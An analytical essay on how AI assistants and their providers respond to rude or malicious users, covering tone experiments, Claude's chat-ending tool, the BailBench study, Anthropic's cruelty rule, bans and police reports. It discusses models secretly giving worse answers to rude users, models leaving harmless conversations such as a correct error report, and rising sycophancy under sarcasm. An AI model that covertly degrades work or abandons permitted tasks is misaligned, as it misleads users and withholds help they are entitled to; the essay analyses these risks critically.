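Users can see when an assistant pauses or refuses. An assistant can also withdraw without announcing it, by giving a rude user sloppier code or thinner research in a reply that looks normal. The table from Guey and colleagues may show a mild version of this, since its totals imply that at least 49 of the 384 final replies neither stepped back nor contained any work on the task. Some of these may have been reasonable requests for more information, but others may have been only apologies.

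Lower-quality work is harder to detect than missing work, and the experiments on it conflict. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It got 84.8% right when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test for a larger paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), and the scores were 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones.

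The larger paper also tested four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects, using seven tones and ten runs each. The threatening prompts included warnings that the user would destroy the model if it answered wrongly. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 82.4% with neutral prompts to 71.2% with threats, but the same threats slightly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy.

The pattern changed again in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), which ran a similar test with new prompts and told the models to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both experiments.

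| Model | Neutral, first test | Threat, first test | Neutral, with reasoning | Threat, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 87.0 |

In three of the four models, the effect of a threat changed direction, and GPT-5-nano's large drop disappeared. The wording of the threats also differed, so reasoning may not fully explain these changes, but the 11-point drop is not a reliable measure of how rudeness affects models in general.

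In the second experiment, tone changed the average length of answers substantially, by an amount that depended on the model, but never changed accuracy by more than three points. GPT-4o wrote about 17% less when the prompt was rude than when it was neutral. The rude prompt also told the model not to give any extra text, so the shorter answers may show that it followed this instruction rather than that it made less effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote about a third more in response to the same prompt.

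Other tests of factual knowledge have mostly found small effects. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,446 questions in six subjects. Very rude prompts reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, but the effects largely disappeared across all subjects combined. *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that threats had no meaningful overall effect on difficult tests, although accuracy on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically and unpredictably.

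Rude users get somewhat worse results when the task is more like real work. *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) reports that neutral prompts produced the most correct answers on average in coding tests that included Claude Opus 4.6. Sarcasm reduced the correctness score by 9.0% and sharply increased sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. A University of Regensburg (2026) summary of 18,000 simulated conversations with a cooking assistant reports that impolite users got less efficient answers.

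*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the debugging user's situation. The study tested AI agents that make bookings or handle customer requests by operating other software. A second model played a user who either cooperated or became impatient after a failure or delay and began to insult, threaten or hurry the agent. Even when impatient, the user supplied all the information the agent needed.

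GPT-4.1-mini completed 92.7% of the booking tasks for cooperative users and 90.7% for impatient ones, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 62.6% to 47.5%. Shim and colleagues think apologies partly explain the drop. All the models apologised far more to angry users, and each agent had only 30 steps to finish a task, so apologising left fewer steps for the booking. This gave the user more reason to be angry. These users did get less help, but that looks more like a side effect of clumsy politeness than a penalty for rudeness.

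A later test, *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), used 580 tasks and simulated users with emotions such as anger, fear and sadness. Agents often failed, but the test had no neutral users for comparison, so we can't tell how much anger contributed to the failures. Replies with empathetic language came with more follow-up questions, which is consistent with the idea that soothing the user can interfere with the task.

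Some models' replies also deteriorate when users repeatedly reject their answers. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that in over 70% of eight-turn test conversations of this kind, the largest Gemma model's replies expressed strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. At worst, Gemma's replies broke down completely, which is no more useful than a refusal to someone who needs working code. The rejections didn't have to be rude to cause this.

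Hostile users sometimes get worse help, but rudeness does not consistently lower quality, and there is no good evidence that models deliberately retaliate. In the first 570-question test, flattery hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite more than threats did, reducing its accuracy to 60.5%. In the experiment by Shim and colleagues, chatty users who kept changing the subject generally hurt performance more than angry ones did. Retaliation would not explain either result. However, most of the tone experiments added a single rude sentence to an exam question, often using small, cheap models, so they are weak evidence of how a stronger model behaves after dozens of insults.

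### Why a hidden drop is worse than an open refusal

If a provider trained its assistant to give abusive users worse code without telling them, the result would do badly on all six questions.

An acceptable reason for giving an abusive user worse code is hard to find. Worse code doesn't spare the model an abusive exchange, because the exchange continues and the user will probably get angrier when the code fails. It doesn't protect other people either, since a harmless debugging task poses no danger to them. It might save the provider money, but a refusal would save more. The most natural remaining explanation is retaliation.

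An open refusal also leaves the user free to go elsewhere, whereas a bad answer can leave them worse off than if they had never asked. For example, the assistant might stop the program from crashing on empty files but introduce a fault that deletes the last line of every non-empty file. The user would have paid for the answer, spent an evening on it and lost data. Colleagues who use the program would lose data too, even though they had no part in the abuse.

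When an assistant responds to abuse by giving worse answers without telling the user, the user can't easily repair the situation. Someone who reads "I'll continue if you stop insulting me" knows what to change, but a user who isn't told about the penalty has no reason to apologise and can't tell when it has ended. They also can't tell which answers are affected, so they have reason to doubt even correct ones.

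The argument for hiding the drop in quality is stronger when the user is dangerous. A user who asks for ransomware and is openly refused knows to try a different wording, while a program that secretly fails might waste their time. But this relies on deception and on the model judging the user correctly, and a security researcher mistaken for a criminal would have no way to find out. The argument also doesn't extend to people who are merely rude, since they have no dangerous project to disrupt.

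An accidental drop is different. The agents that ran out of steps while apologising were not punishing anyone, but the user still lost the booking. The longer a provider knows about the problem without fixing it, the harder it is to call the drop accidental. Testing a model on the same tasks with calm and abusive users before release would reveal at least the larger gaps.

### Pausing and leaving under the six questions

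Soft withdrawal does well on most of the questions. It normally leaves the user no worse off than if they had never asked, lasts only until they resume, and removes only the help. The assistant usually gives a reason too. For example, Claude Fable 5 addressed the user's tone in 47 of its 48 final replies.

The scope of the pause is more debatable, because the model stops harmless work in response to insults. If the provider only wants to discourage rudeness, a pause goes further than necessary, since GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 mostly objected to the insults and kept working. But a pause is roughly the minimum if the aim is to spare the model the exchange, because continuing the task would prolong it. People who disagree about whether models have interests will therefore disagree about whether a pause is excessive, even if they agree on the facts.

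The condition an assistant sets for resuming also matters. An assistant that says "I'll continue when you're ready to work on the code" is setting a condition about what happens next. Demanding an apology first is more like payback, because the user must make up for past messages even if the next one would be civil.

Hard disengagement is more difficult to defend. In an ordinary chat it may cause no more than a pause, because the user can type again or open a new conversation. An agent that stops halfway through changing a set of files could do more damage, unless it first restores them or explains what remains unfinished. The final message is often poor as well. None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 48 final replies mentioned the user's tone. In a typical one, the model said only that it understood and would leave the conversation there, which avoids condemning the user but gives them no reason.

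The main problem with an announced departure is its duration. A pause and an announced departure both stop the work, and neither prevents the user from sending another insult. The departure adds only the claim that the work cannot resume. This claim protects neither the model nor anyone else, so it is the part that looks most like punishment, even if no one at the provider chose the wording. Providers could remove it by training the model to add one sentence explaining how to resume.

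## How a model ends a conversation

Several models in the experiment by Guey and colleagues announced that they were leaving, but the message box stayed open. To close a chat, a model needs a tool, meaning a function in the surrounding software that it triggers by writing a command. The provider decides whether to supply the tool and writes the instructions for using it.

### Chatbots that closed chats before Claude

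Microsoft's Bing Chat was already ending conversations in 2023. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. An automated classifier could end the chat and, if the versions of the model's instructions that users posted online are accurate, so could the model itself. One version required the model to end the conversation whenever it was in a confrontation with the user, or merely in "stress, or tension". Another required it to "disengage gracefully" from adversarial users.

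Users complained that Bing Chat closed too many conversations. One titled a post on Microsoft's forum "Bing keeps ending my conversation for no freaking reason". Ensign and colleagues think this happened because Microsoft ended conversations mainly to avoid controversial output, and they found no sign that Microsoft meant to protect the model. Tension is also a much broader trigger than abuse, because a user who correctly insists that the chatbot has made a mistake causes tension too.

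Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, lets its model block a user from all chats and choose how long the block lasts, with longer blocks for repeated or very serious offences. The model can also block someone permanently, though Ensign and colleagues report that this tends to happen only after abuse or serious violations of the terms. These blocks are in effect suspensions and bans, which Anthropic leaves to its Safeguards Team.

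### How Claude closes a chat

Anthropic announced Claude's tool for ending conversations in August 2025, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer chat interfaces. When a user is insulting or makes harmful requests, Claude must first try several times to steer the conversation towards something productive. It may end the chat only if those attempts fail and a productive exchange seems hopeless. Ensign and colleagues also list an instruction to give an explicit warning beforehand. If Claude follows these instructions, the user will have a chance to stop before the chat ends.

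A user can also ask Claude to end the chat. According to Ensign and colleagues, the user must first confirm that they understand the ending is permanent. Users can make this request without having been abusive, so a closed chat does not show that the user did anything wrong.

Anthropic makes an exception for users who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Claude should keep talking to them, however abusive they are. An abrupt ending could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to, though some people want chatbots to end such conversations for the user's own good.

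The exception for people who might harm others is harder to apply, because Anthropic's examples of harmful requests include attempts to get information for large-scale violence. A user who asks how to attack a crowd might seem to meet both the conditions for ending a chat and the exception to them. Presumably, the word "imminent" separates someone who keeps asking about weapons from someone who seems about to use one. Ensign and colleagues wrote test prompts for the imminent case, including one from a user who wanted help covering up a bomb in a crowded building. The model refused but did not end the chat. According to them, it stayed because it had a chance to talk the user out of the attack.

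When a model ends a chat, the user's other conversations are unaffected. The user can also edit and retry earlier messages in the closed chat, which creates a new branch. Anthropic added this option so that people would not lose important long conversations. The debugging user, for example, could replace a message full of insults with a polite one and carry on with the error report and earlier fixes still in place. Users who find an ending surprising can send feedback, and Anthropic calls the model's ability to end chats an ongoing experiment.

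Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice the function, even when they discuss highly controversial issues with Claude. Outsiders can't check this, because the company has published no figures on how often Claude closes a chat, according to Goa (2026) in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. A reporter at The Decoder tried to trigger the function for *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but the model kept chatting. That result is consistent with an instruction to end chats only as a last resort, but also with a function that hardly ever works.

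There is also little public information about which newer models have the function. CBS News still described it as a feature of Claude Opus in October 2026. But Anthropic now relies on it to enforce a rule about all its models, so it is probably not limited to the two models from 2025.

### What models do when they can leave

Ensign and colleagues wanted to know how often models would leave a conversation, or "bail", if they had the option. Fish works at Anthropic, and the study came out in the same month as Claude's function. It offered models three ways out:

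- a tool that the model could call at any time
- a string of text, SWITCHCONVERSATION, that the model could write in its reply
- a "well-being check", which the researchers inserted after a reply and then removed, asking the model to choose one symbol to continue or another to leave.

In each case, the instructions stated that the model's choice would not affect the current conversation. The study therefore measured choices that had no consequences, though some models acted as if they did. One small Qwen model called the tool 13 times with no effect, then agreed to write the story the user wanted.

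The researchers took real conversations between people and ChatGPT models and had three other models, all free to download, answer each user message. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

Those figures are probably too high, for two reasons. The models often misread the well-being check. If a user had been asking for translations, for example, the model might treat the check as more text to translate. Of 8,319 conversations in which the Qwen model favoured leaving, 1,852 (22%) were mistakes of this or a similar kind. The conversations also contained replies that a different model had written, which alone raised the rate of leaving by up to four times. Ensign and colleagues could not explain why. Allowing for both problems, they estimate that the real rates are between 0.06% and 7%.

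The corrections lower the estimates, but the highest is still more than a hundred times the lowest. Much of this spread comes from how the researchers offered the option to leave. The same model left in response to different prompts depending on which of the three methods they used, and the order of the options could matter a great deal. In an extreme case, a small model called Hermes chose to leave in 59% of trials with harmless prompts when the option to leave came first, but in only 11% when it came second. A provider couldn't build a sensible product by just giving a model a way to leave and trusting it to use it well.

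The researchers also built BailBench, a test that let them compare many more models. It contains 1,630 single messages, most of them harmful requests. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models that anyone can download.

Models can end conversations they should continue. Qwen sometimes chose to leave after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, explaining that it could no longer trust itself to give accurate information. A user debugging code might lose a chat this way. Qwen also left some emotional conversations, including ones about writer's block. Ensign and colleagues worry that a model that ends a discussion of normal bodily functions could make people ashamed of them.

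Models may also stay in a conversation when they have reason to leave. The instructions for the tool that ends a conversation come at the start, and they may have less effect on the model as the conversation gets longer. Zeng and colleagues found that insults and threats become more common as conversations go on, so the instructions may have the least effect when the model has the most reason to use the tool. Ensign and colleagues add that a last-resort rule like Claude's may prevent a model from leaving in some cases where leaving would be justified.

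The size of this second error is hard to know because BailBench leaves out abusive users. Each test is a single message, so a user can't become abusive over the course of a conversation. Abuse was among the reasons for leaving in the real conversations, but the study doesn't report a separate rate for it. The most detailed research on models leaving conversations therefore provides little evidence about abuse, one of the main situations Anthropic built its function for.

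The study gives better evidence on how leaving differs from refusing. Models left without having refused anything in up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and the method. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules, generally made two Qwen models refuse less often but leave more often. With some jailbreaks, a model left without refusing on up to 34% of the BailBench prompts, compared with 0–2% normally. A follow-up, *What drives LLM bail*, found that adjusting a single feature inside a model changed how often it left but barely affected how often it refused. A tool for leaving might therefore catch some misuse that refusals miss, though a provider would need to confirm this on stronger models.

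None of this shows that the models were uncomfortable. The well-being check invited that interpretation with a question about whether the model had "felt disrespected, upset, uncomfortable". The researchers also gave Qwen a tool that only produced a random word, and Qwen used that to avoid awkward questions too. If a model will use any available tool to avoid answering, its use of an exit is weak evidence that it wants to leave.

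### The rule against cruelty

For more than a year after August 2025, Anthropic's only publicised response to abuse of its models was closing the chat. Since 12 November 2026, a one-line rule in its usage policy has forbidden users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule comes last in a section on cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, after bans on encouraging suicide, sharing intimate images without consent and harassing people. TechRadar points out that it is the only item in the section that protects the AI.

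Anthropic's announcement exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing, but the section of the policy that contains the rule does not mention these exemptions. Other sections do include exceptions, such as one for authorised security research. A novelist who writes a torture scene with Claude can argue that the scene isn't "needless" and cite the announcement. But Anthropic could later interpret the rule more strictly without changing the policy.

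Researchers who insult Claude to see how it responds are exempt from the cruelty rule, and the work of Guey and colleagues would be too. But the policy separately forbids jailbreaking without Anthropic's permission, so the exemption may not help a researcher who uses threats to get forbidden output.

Closing the chat is still the main way to enforce the rule. Anthropic announced this feature for its own chat apps, where it works best. But the rule also covers people who use Claude through another company's product. If a shop's customer-service bot runs on Claude and has no tool for closing chats, either the shop has to build one or someone has to act against an account.

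### When a closed chat could lead to a ban

Before the rule, nothing specifically prohibited users from tormenting Claude in one chat after another. Claude could close each chat, but the user could then open a new one. This behaviour now breaches the user's contract with Anthropic. Closing the chat has no legal effect of its own, because the breach is the user's behaviour.

This gives Anthropic grounds to act on a pattern of abuse across chats, which Claude usually can't see. Ten insults in one chat may be minor, but ten in each of fifty chats is clearly sustained abuse. If the user opens a new chat each time one ends, only action against the account will stop the abuse.

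A closed chat could start to count as proof of a violation. Anthropic may act against an account on suspicion alone, and a list of closed chats would be an easy basis for suspicion. That list would include chats that users had asked Claude to close, as well as chats that Claude closed by mistake. The mistaken closures could outnumber the correct ones even if Claude were very accurate.

Suppose one chat in 1,000 involves sustained cruelty, and Claude closes 90% of these and wrongly closes one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of a million chats, it would correctly close 900 and wrongly close 999, so more than half of the closed chats would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, and the true ones are unknown, but the problem arises whenever real cruelty is rare. A user whose chat is wrongly closed loses a few seconds if there is no further penalty, but if a ban might follow, somebody needs to read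 the conversation first.

### The dispute over protecting a model

Anthropic's case for the function starts with tests of Claude Opus 4 before its release. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and "a pattern of apparent distress" when real users wanted harmful content. It also tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could. The company concludes that easy steps to reduce the risk of Claude suffering are worth taking, without concluding that Claude can suffer.

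The strength of this argument depends on how likely an abusive chat is to harm the model and how much closing it inconveniences the user. Goa reports that Fish put the chance that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance at 15–20%. Both figures are estimates rather than measurements, and the model's may only reflect its training. If there were a 15% chance that an abusive chat harms the model, closing the chat would be worthwhile as long as that harm was at least seven times as bad as the inconvenience to the user. Because the inconvenience is tiny, even a small harm would meet that condition.

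A ban is much harder to justify in this way. The user loses far more than when a chat ends, and the only extra benefit is that the model avoids any abuse the same person would have sent later. Someone who lost their temper once might not have sent any more. Uncertainty about moral status is therefore a good argument for letting Claude close a chat, but a weak one for closing the account of anyone except a persistent abuser.

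Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who according to TechRadar also opposes rights and legal personhood for AIs, fears that Anthropic is making Claude harder to control by training it to think it may be conscious. He objects mainly to what the model learns about itself, not to its ability to end a chat. Bing Chat closed conversations for other reasons, so a provider could keep the function without mentioning welfare. The function also gives Claude little power, because Anthropic sets the conditions for its use and can remove it. Suleyman could reply that the welfare explanation is harmful even if the function gives Claude little power. Ensign and colleagues list a related risk, that models which come to expect an exit might report distress when they don't have one. That would be a reason for companies to describe the function carefully to their models, but it falls far short of making a model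 uncontrollable.

Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die*, take the possibility of AI welfare seriously but argue that the function for ending conversations might harm the thing it is supposed to protect. They think that if anything about Claude has interests, it is probably the instance, the Claude that exists within a single conversation. Two instances share no information and may behave quite differently, which makes them more like separate people with similar brains than one person doing two things at once.

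On the theory of identity they favour, an instance survives only as long as its beliefs and desires continue, which is normally for one chat. Permanently ending the chat would therefore end the instance. Editing an earlier message doesn't clearly save the instance, since few people would count being reset to their 2015 selves as survival. They argue that Anthropic has therefore offered Claude something like death while describing it as a harmless exit.

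Goldstein and Lederman's argument depends on several disputed claims, including one about personal identity that philosophers have not settled for humans. It also implies that users might kill something when they abandon a chat, which happens all the time, an implication Goldstein and Lederman accept. But their practical complaint is that Claude has not given informed consent. Anthropic could partly address this by describing the possible stakes in the instructions for the tool.

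### The function under the six questions

Conversation ending seems meant to protect rather than punish. Claude must try to get a conversation back on track before ending it, and will also end a chat if the user politely asks.

When Claude ends a conversation, it closes only that conversation. The user keeps their other chats and the text of the closed one, and is no worse off than if they had never used Claude. Any harmless work in the conversation stops too, but the user can resume it by editing a message. That branch of the chat stays closed permanently, but the user can start a new one immediately.

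The message to the user, "Chat ended by Claude", is the weakest part. It doesn't condemn anyone, but it gives no reason. The user has to infer the reason from Claude's warning and its earlier attempts to redirect the conversation. If Claude skips the warning, the user may be as puzzled as the people who complained about Bing Chat.

The function does well on these questions partly because it has so little effect. A user can edit the last message and keep insulting Claude in the same chat. If each instance has its own welfare, as Goldstein and Lederman think, ending the chat may only expose another instance to the abuse.

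### The rule under the six questions

The rule's aim is less obvious than the function's, because the rule depends on the user's purpose. If cruel messages harm a model, they presumably do so whether the sender is a bully or a researcher. When we want to know how much to blame someone, we usually ask about their purpose, and doing so here would bring the rule closer to punishment.

A more innocent explanation is that research and fiction have value, and a company might accept some risk to the model for their sake, as many people accept animal experiments in medicine but not cruelty to animals for fun. On this reading, "needless" means that nothing worthwhile would be lost by stopping. Both explanations fit the wording, so how Anthropic enforces the rule will be better evidence of its aim.

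If Anthropic only closes chats, users lose nothing more under the rule than they already did under the chat-ending function, and the answers on baseline, scope, duration and side losses stay the same. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* describes the rule as a plan to "punish cruelty toward its robots" and "enforce politeness". That is exaggerated, because users may still be rude and the main sanction is having to open a new chat.

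The answers change if Anthropic suspends or bans the user instead. A suspension would also stop the user's harmless work in other chats, and the policy's sentence on suspension sets no time limit. A ban would harm the user even more. Both measures are easier to justify when someone has come back many times to torment the model, because closing chats has plainly failed to stop them. Even then, limiting the number of new chats might be enough.

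The wording of a notice would also matter, because the rule shares a section with bans on promoting suicide and bullying people. If Anthropic quoted the section's title, it would be accusing the user of cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, which is a serious charge against someone who has only shouted at software. Anthropic could instead quote the messages that led to the decision and state what has to change.

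## How accounts are restricted, suspended and banned

Closing a chat does little to stop misuse, so providers usually have to act against the account. Suppose the user who wants ransomware to attack a hospital keeps rewording the request over several days. The contract sets out what the provider may do to the account, and the provider's help pages give some idea of what it actually does.

### One flagged account at three companies

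Anthropic would have ample grounds to act, since its usage policy forbids creating ransomware and lets the company terminate access over one suspected violation. *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, an Anthropic help page, lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of that policy, breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. The word "repeated" suggests that a user would not lose their account over a single request for ransomware, but the policy does not guarantee this.

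The terms of service are broader still, forbidding conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Outside Europe, the company may suspend a user's access at any time without notice. Its September 2025 terms for European consumers are more specific, allowing a ban without notice if the company believes the user has materially breached the terms, if the law requires it, or if security concerns leave no time to give notice.

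Software usually detects ransomware prompts first, but Anthropic doesn't state on its user safety page when a person looks at a flagged chat. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida arrest report with a little more detail. According to the investigators, Anthropic monitors chats for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and the user's statements went to human reviewers because they were so severe.

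Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy. For customers who connect software to its models through an API, warnings depend on the number of violations across the whole account, so one employee's prompts could bring a warning to an entire company. The help page doesn't give the thresholds or guarantee a warning before a ban.

If the ransomware user continues, Anthropic may apply the stricter filters described earlier, or throttle or limit access. "Limit" could cover moving the user to a weaker model, but Anthropic's policy doesn't mention this. The difference between a suspension and a ban is also unclear. The help page uses "banned", "suspended", "terminated" and "disabled" for what seems to be the same situation, and it gives no length for a suspension. A locked-out user may therefore not know whether the account will reopen.

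OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* tells users of ChatGPT and its other services to avoid prompts that could produce forbidden content. It also advises them to check that only authorised people are using the account, since a user can receive a warning for someone else's prompts. Users who have lost access but never got an email can contact the help centre.

Google describes a clearer order of steps. If a user breaks the rules of Gemini, its AI assistant, or Antigravity, its coding app, Google's standard approach is to warn the user first and then disable that particular service, according to a statement of 30 November 2026 reproduced by NDTV Profit. Google's policy on generative AI also allows it to restrict the user's whole Google account in certain circumstances after repeated violations. The statement doesn't mention this possibility.

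### What providers use bans for

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but the total doesn't show what the users had done. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is more informative because it describes individual cases.

OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one customer of its API over a romance scam it calls "Date Bait", which very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for a fake dating service, aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to the messaging app Telegram, where a "mentor" pressed each victim to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks. Finally, the scammers invented extra fees to extract one large payment, which they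 called the "kill".

Much of what the scammers asked for was harmless in itself. They used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse financial accounts and learn how to connect software to the API. In isolated cases, users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A model that refused only harmful requests would have kept helping with all of this, which was a good reason to close the accounts.

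The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI does not report whether the scam stopped after the ban, moved to another company's model or carried on by hand.

In another case, OpenAI banned an account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that Chinese law enforcement had launched the campaign anyway, without OpenAI's model. The wider effort appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers.

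The campaign went ahead after a refusal, not after the ban, so it doesn't prove the ban failed. Still, a group that could plan a campaign without ChatGPT can probably edit its reports without it too. OpenAI learned about the wider effort from reports the user pasted in, and closing the account presumably cut off that information. But OpenAI publishes these cases so that other companies can recognise similar activity, and publishing them may do more good than the ban itself.

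### New accounts and other models

Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new account, but someone who broke the rule against ransomware will probably break this one too. TechRadar's *I'm not risking my Gmail account* quotes a Reddit user who had lost ChatGPT and Claude accounts and didn't care, because they could create new ones.

How much a ban prevents depends partly on how quickly the provider recognises a returning user. In an invented example, a scammer needs one day to set up a new account and the provider needs 29 days to detect it, so repeated bans keep the scammer off the service for only one day in 30. If the provider detected the new account in one day, the same bans would keep the scammer off for one day in two. A provider worried about repeat offenders should therefore probably put its effort into faster detection rather than harsher bans.

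A banned user can also turn to another provider's model. OpenAI notes that malicious groups may use several models at different stages of their work, and no single provider can ban someone from all of them. Switching can take more work for an API customer than for someone who only types into a chat window. The API customer in the romance scam, for example, had built software that automated replies with OpenAI's models and would have had to adapt it to another provider's.

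The value of a ban depends partly on how reliably the model refuses. If the model never writes ransomware, banning a user who wants to attack a hospital does little to protect the hospital. The ban matters if the user might eventually find a wording that gets past the refusals, or is getting help with tasks that look innocent individually.

Bans tend to hurt the wrong people most. A scammer with a disposable account is set back about a day, while a long-term user may lose years of saved conversations and a paid subscription.

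### What a banned user can lose

According to Anthropic's help page, banned users can still log in to export their data, including old conversations, or delete their account without contacting the company. But Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. This is reasonable if the ransomware user's chats contain dangerous code, since handing it over would partly defeat the purpose of the ban. Anthropic's European terms, however, let it delete any data associated with an account once it ends the user's access.

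Users can also lose some control over their conversations without being banned. Anthropic lets people opt out of having their chats used to train its models, but the opt-out doesn't cover chats flagged for safety review, including harmless ones that software flags by mistake. The company may use flagged chats to improve its detection of harmful content, among other things.

Users can also lose money. Under the European terms, a subscriber gets no refund if Anthropic ends their access for a material breach. Anthropic can also end a subscription for any reason with 30 days' notice, but then it refunds the unused part. The terms for other countries make payments non-refundable unless the terms or the law provide otherwise.

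A user who pays €240 for a year and loses access after three months is in effect fined €180. The size of the fine depends on the billing date, not on how much harm the user did or how dangerous they are. A ban for the same conduct would cost the user almost nothing the day before renewal and the whole payment the day after. Anthropic could easily refund the unused months, since it already does this when it ends a subscription with notice.

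Colleagues can also lose access when one user breaks the rules. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* includes a clause from Anthropic's commercial terms that allows Anthropic to suspend a business customer's access if "any User" breaks the rules. The suspension can cover all or part of the services, so Anthropic could cut off only the employee who, for example, asked for ransomware. Sometimes Anthropic pauses a whole organisation because of unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing lose access through that organisation. They can ask for a review, but their work stops in the meantime.

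### Google and the fear of losing Gmail

A suspended user's largest loss may be access to services unrelated to AI. In late November 2026, several developers reported that Google had suspended their accounts after they experimented with Gemini 4 Neon, one of its models, and AI Studio, its developer tool. A Google account also gives access to Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos. TechRadar reports that Gemini users on Reddit feared they could lose decades of emails and family pictures over one unclear violation.

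One of the developers, identified only as Noah, complained on X. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that the company had reinstated the account. In its statement of 30 November, Google called the suspension a mistake and denied that it had anything to do with AI. Automated systems that look for signs of hijacked accounts had wrongly flagged Noah's. Google promised fewer such errors and said more users would be able to unlock their accounts by text message. It added that it does not delete emails, photos or files when it temporarily locks an account.

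That explains one suspension, but perhaps not all of them. According to TechRadar, the most common theme on Reddit was that users had connected their Gemini subscriptions to other companies' tools instead of paying for the API. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, announced that Google had revised Antigravity's terms so that users who violated them would lose access only to Antigravity, not to their whole account. Since Google revised the terms, users' fear of losing their whole account was probably reasonable, whatever happened to Noah.

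The most important of the six questions here is scope. If a developer connects a forbidden tool to Antigravity, disabling Antigravity ends the violation. Locking the developer's email as well protects nobody, because the developer was not misusing email. A scammer who has Gemini write fraudulent messages and sends them through Gmail is different, since both services are part of the fraud. Google's policy allows restrictions on the whole account, which may be meant for cases like this, and Google could reassure everyone else by saying so.

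One argument for the broader penalty is that it would deter people. The Reddit user who shrugged off losing ChatGPT and Claude accounts was not willing to risk Gmail. But a penalty that deters by being painful is a punishment. Many users also said on Reddit that they would leave Gemini or use it only through "burner" accounts they wouldn't mind losing. If they use burner accounts, Google will find it harder to recognise someone it has already banned.

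### When a provider tells the police

Reporting a user to the police is a more serious step than any ban, because the state can arrest and imprison people. The report does not itself remove the user's access to the service, and the user may not know about it at first.

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its human reviewers decided to report them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at her home without incident. She later told them that she used AI like a "diary". RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, a Polish news report, adds that she denied intending an attack.

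Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* cites court records for the charge. Prosecutors filed it on 30 September under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. Protos puts the maximum sentence at 15 years. The court appointed a public defender and set the arraignment, where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

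The law applies to threats that someone sends or posts in a way that lets another person see them. A message to a chatbot may not qualify. A human seems to have read these messages only because Anthropic's system passed them to a reviewer, so the defence could argue that the woman wasn't threatening anyone. Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic tells users about its monitoring in its usage policy.

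Anthropic has several standards for deciding when to go to the police. Its privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergencies, which requires a danger of death or serious physical injury. The European terms reserve the right to report users at the company's "sole discretion". A threat to shoot people, followed by news of a gun, could plausibly meet all three standards, while a plan to set fire to an empty car might meet only the two broader ones.

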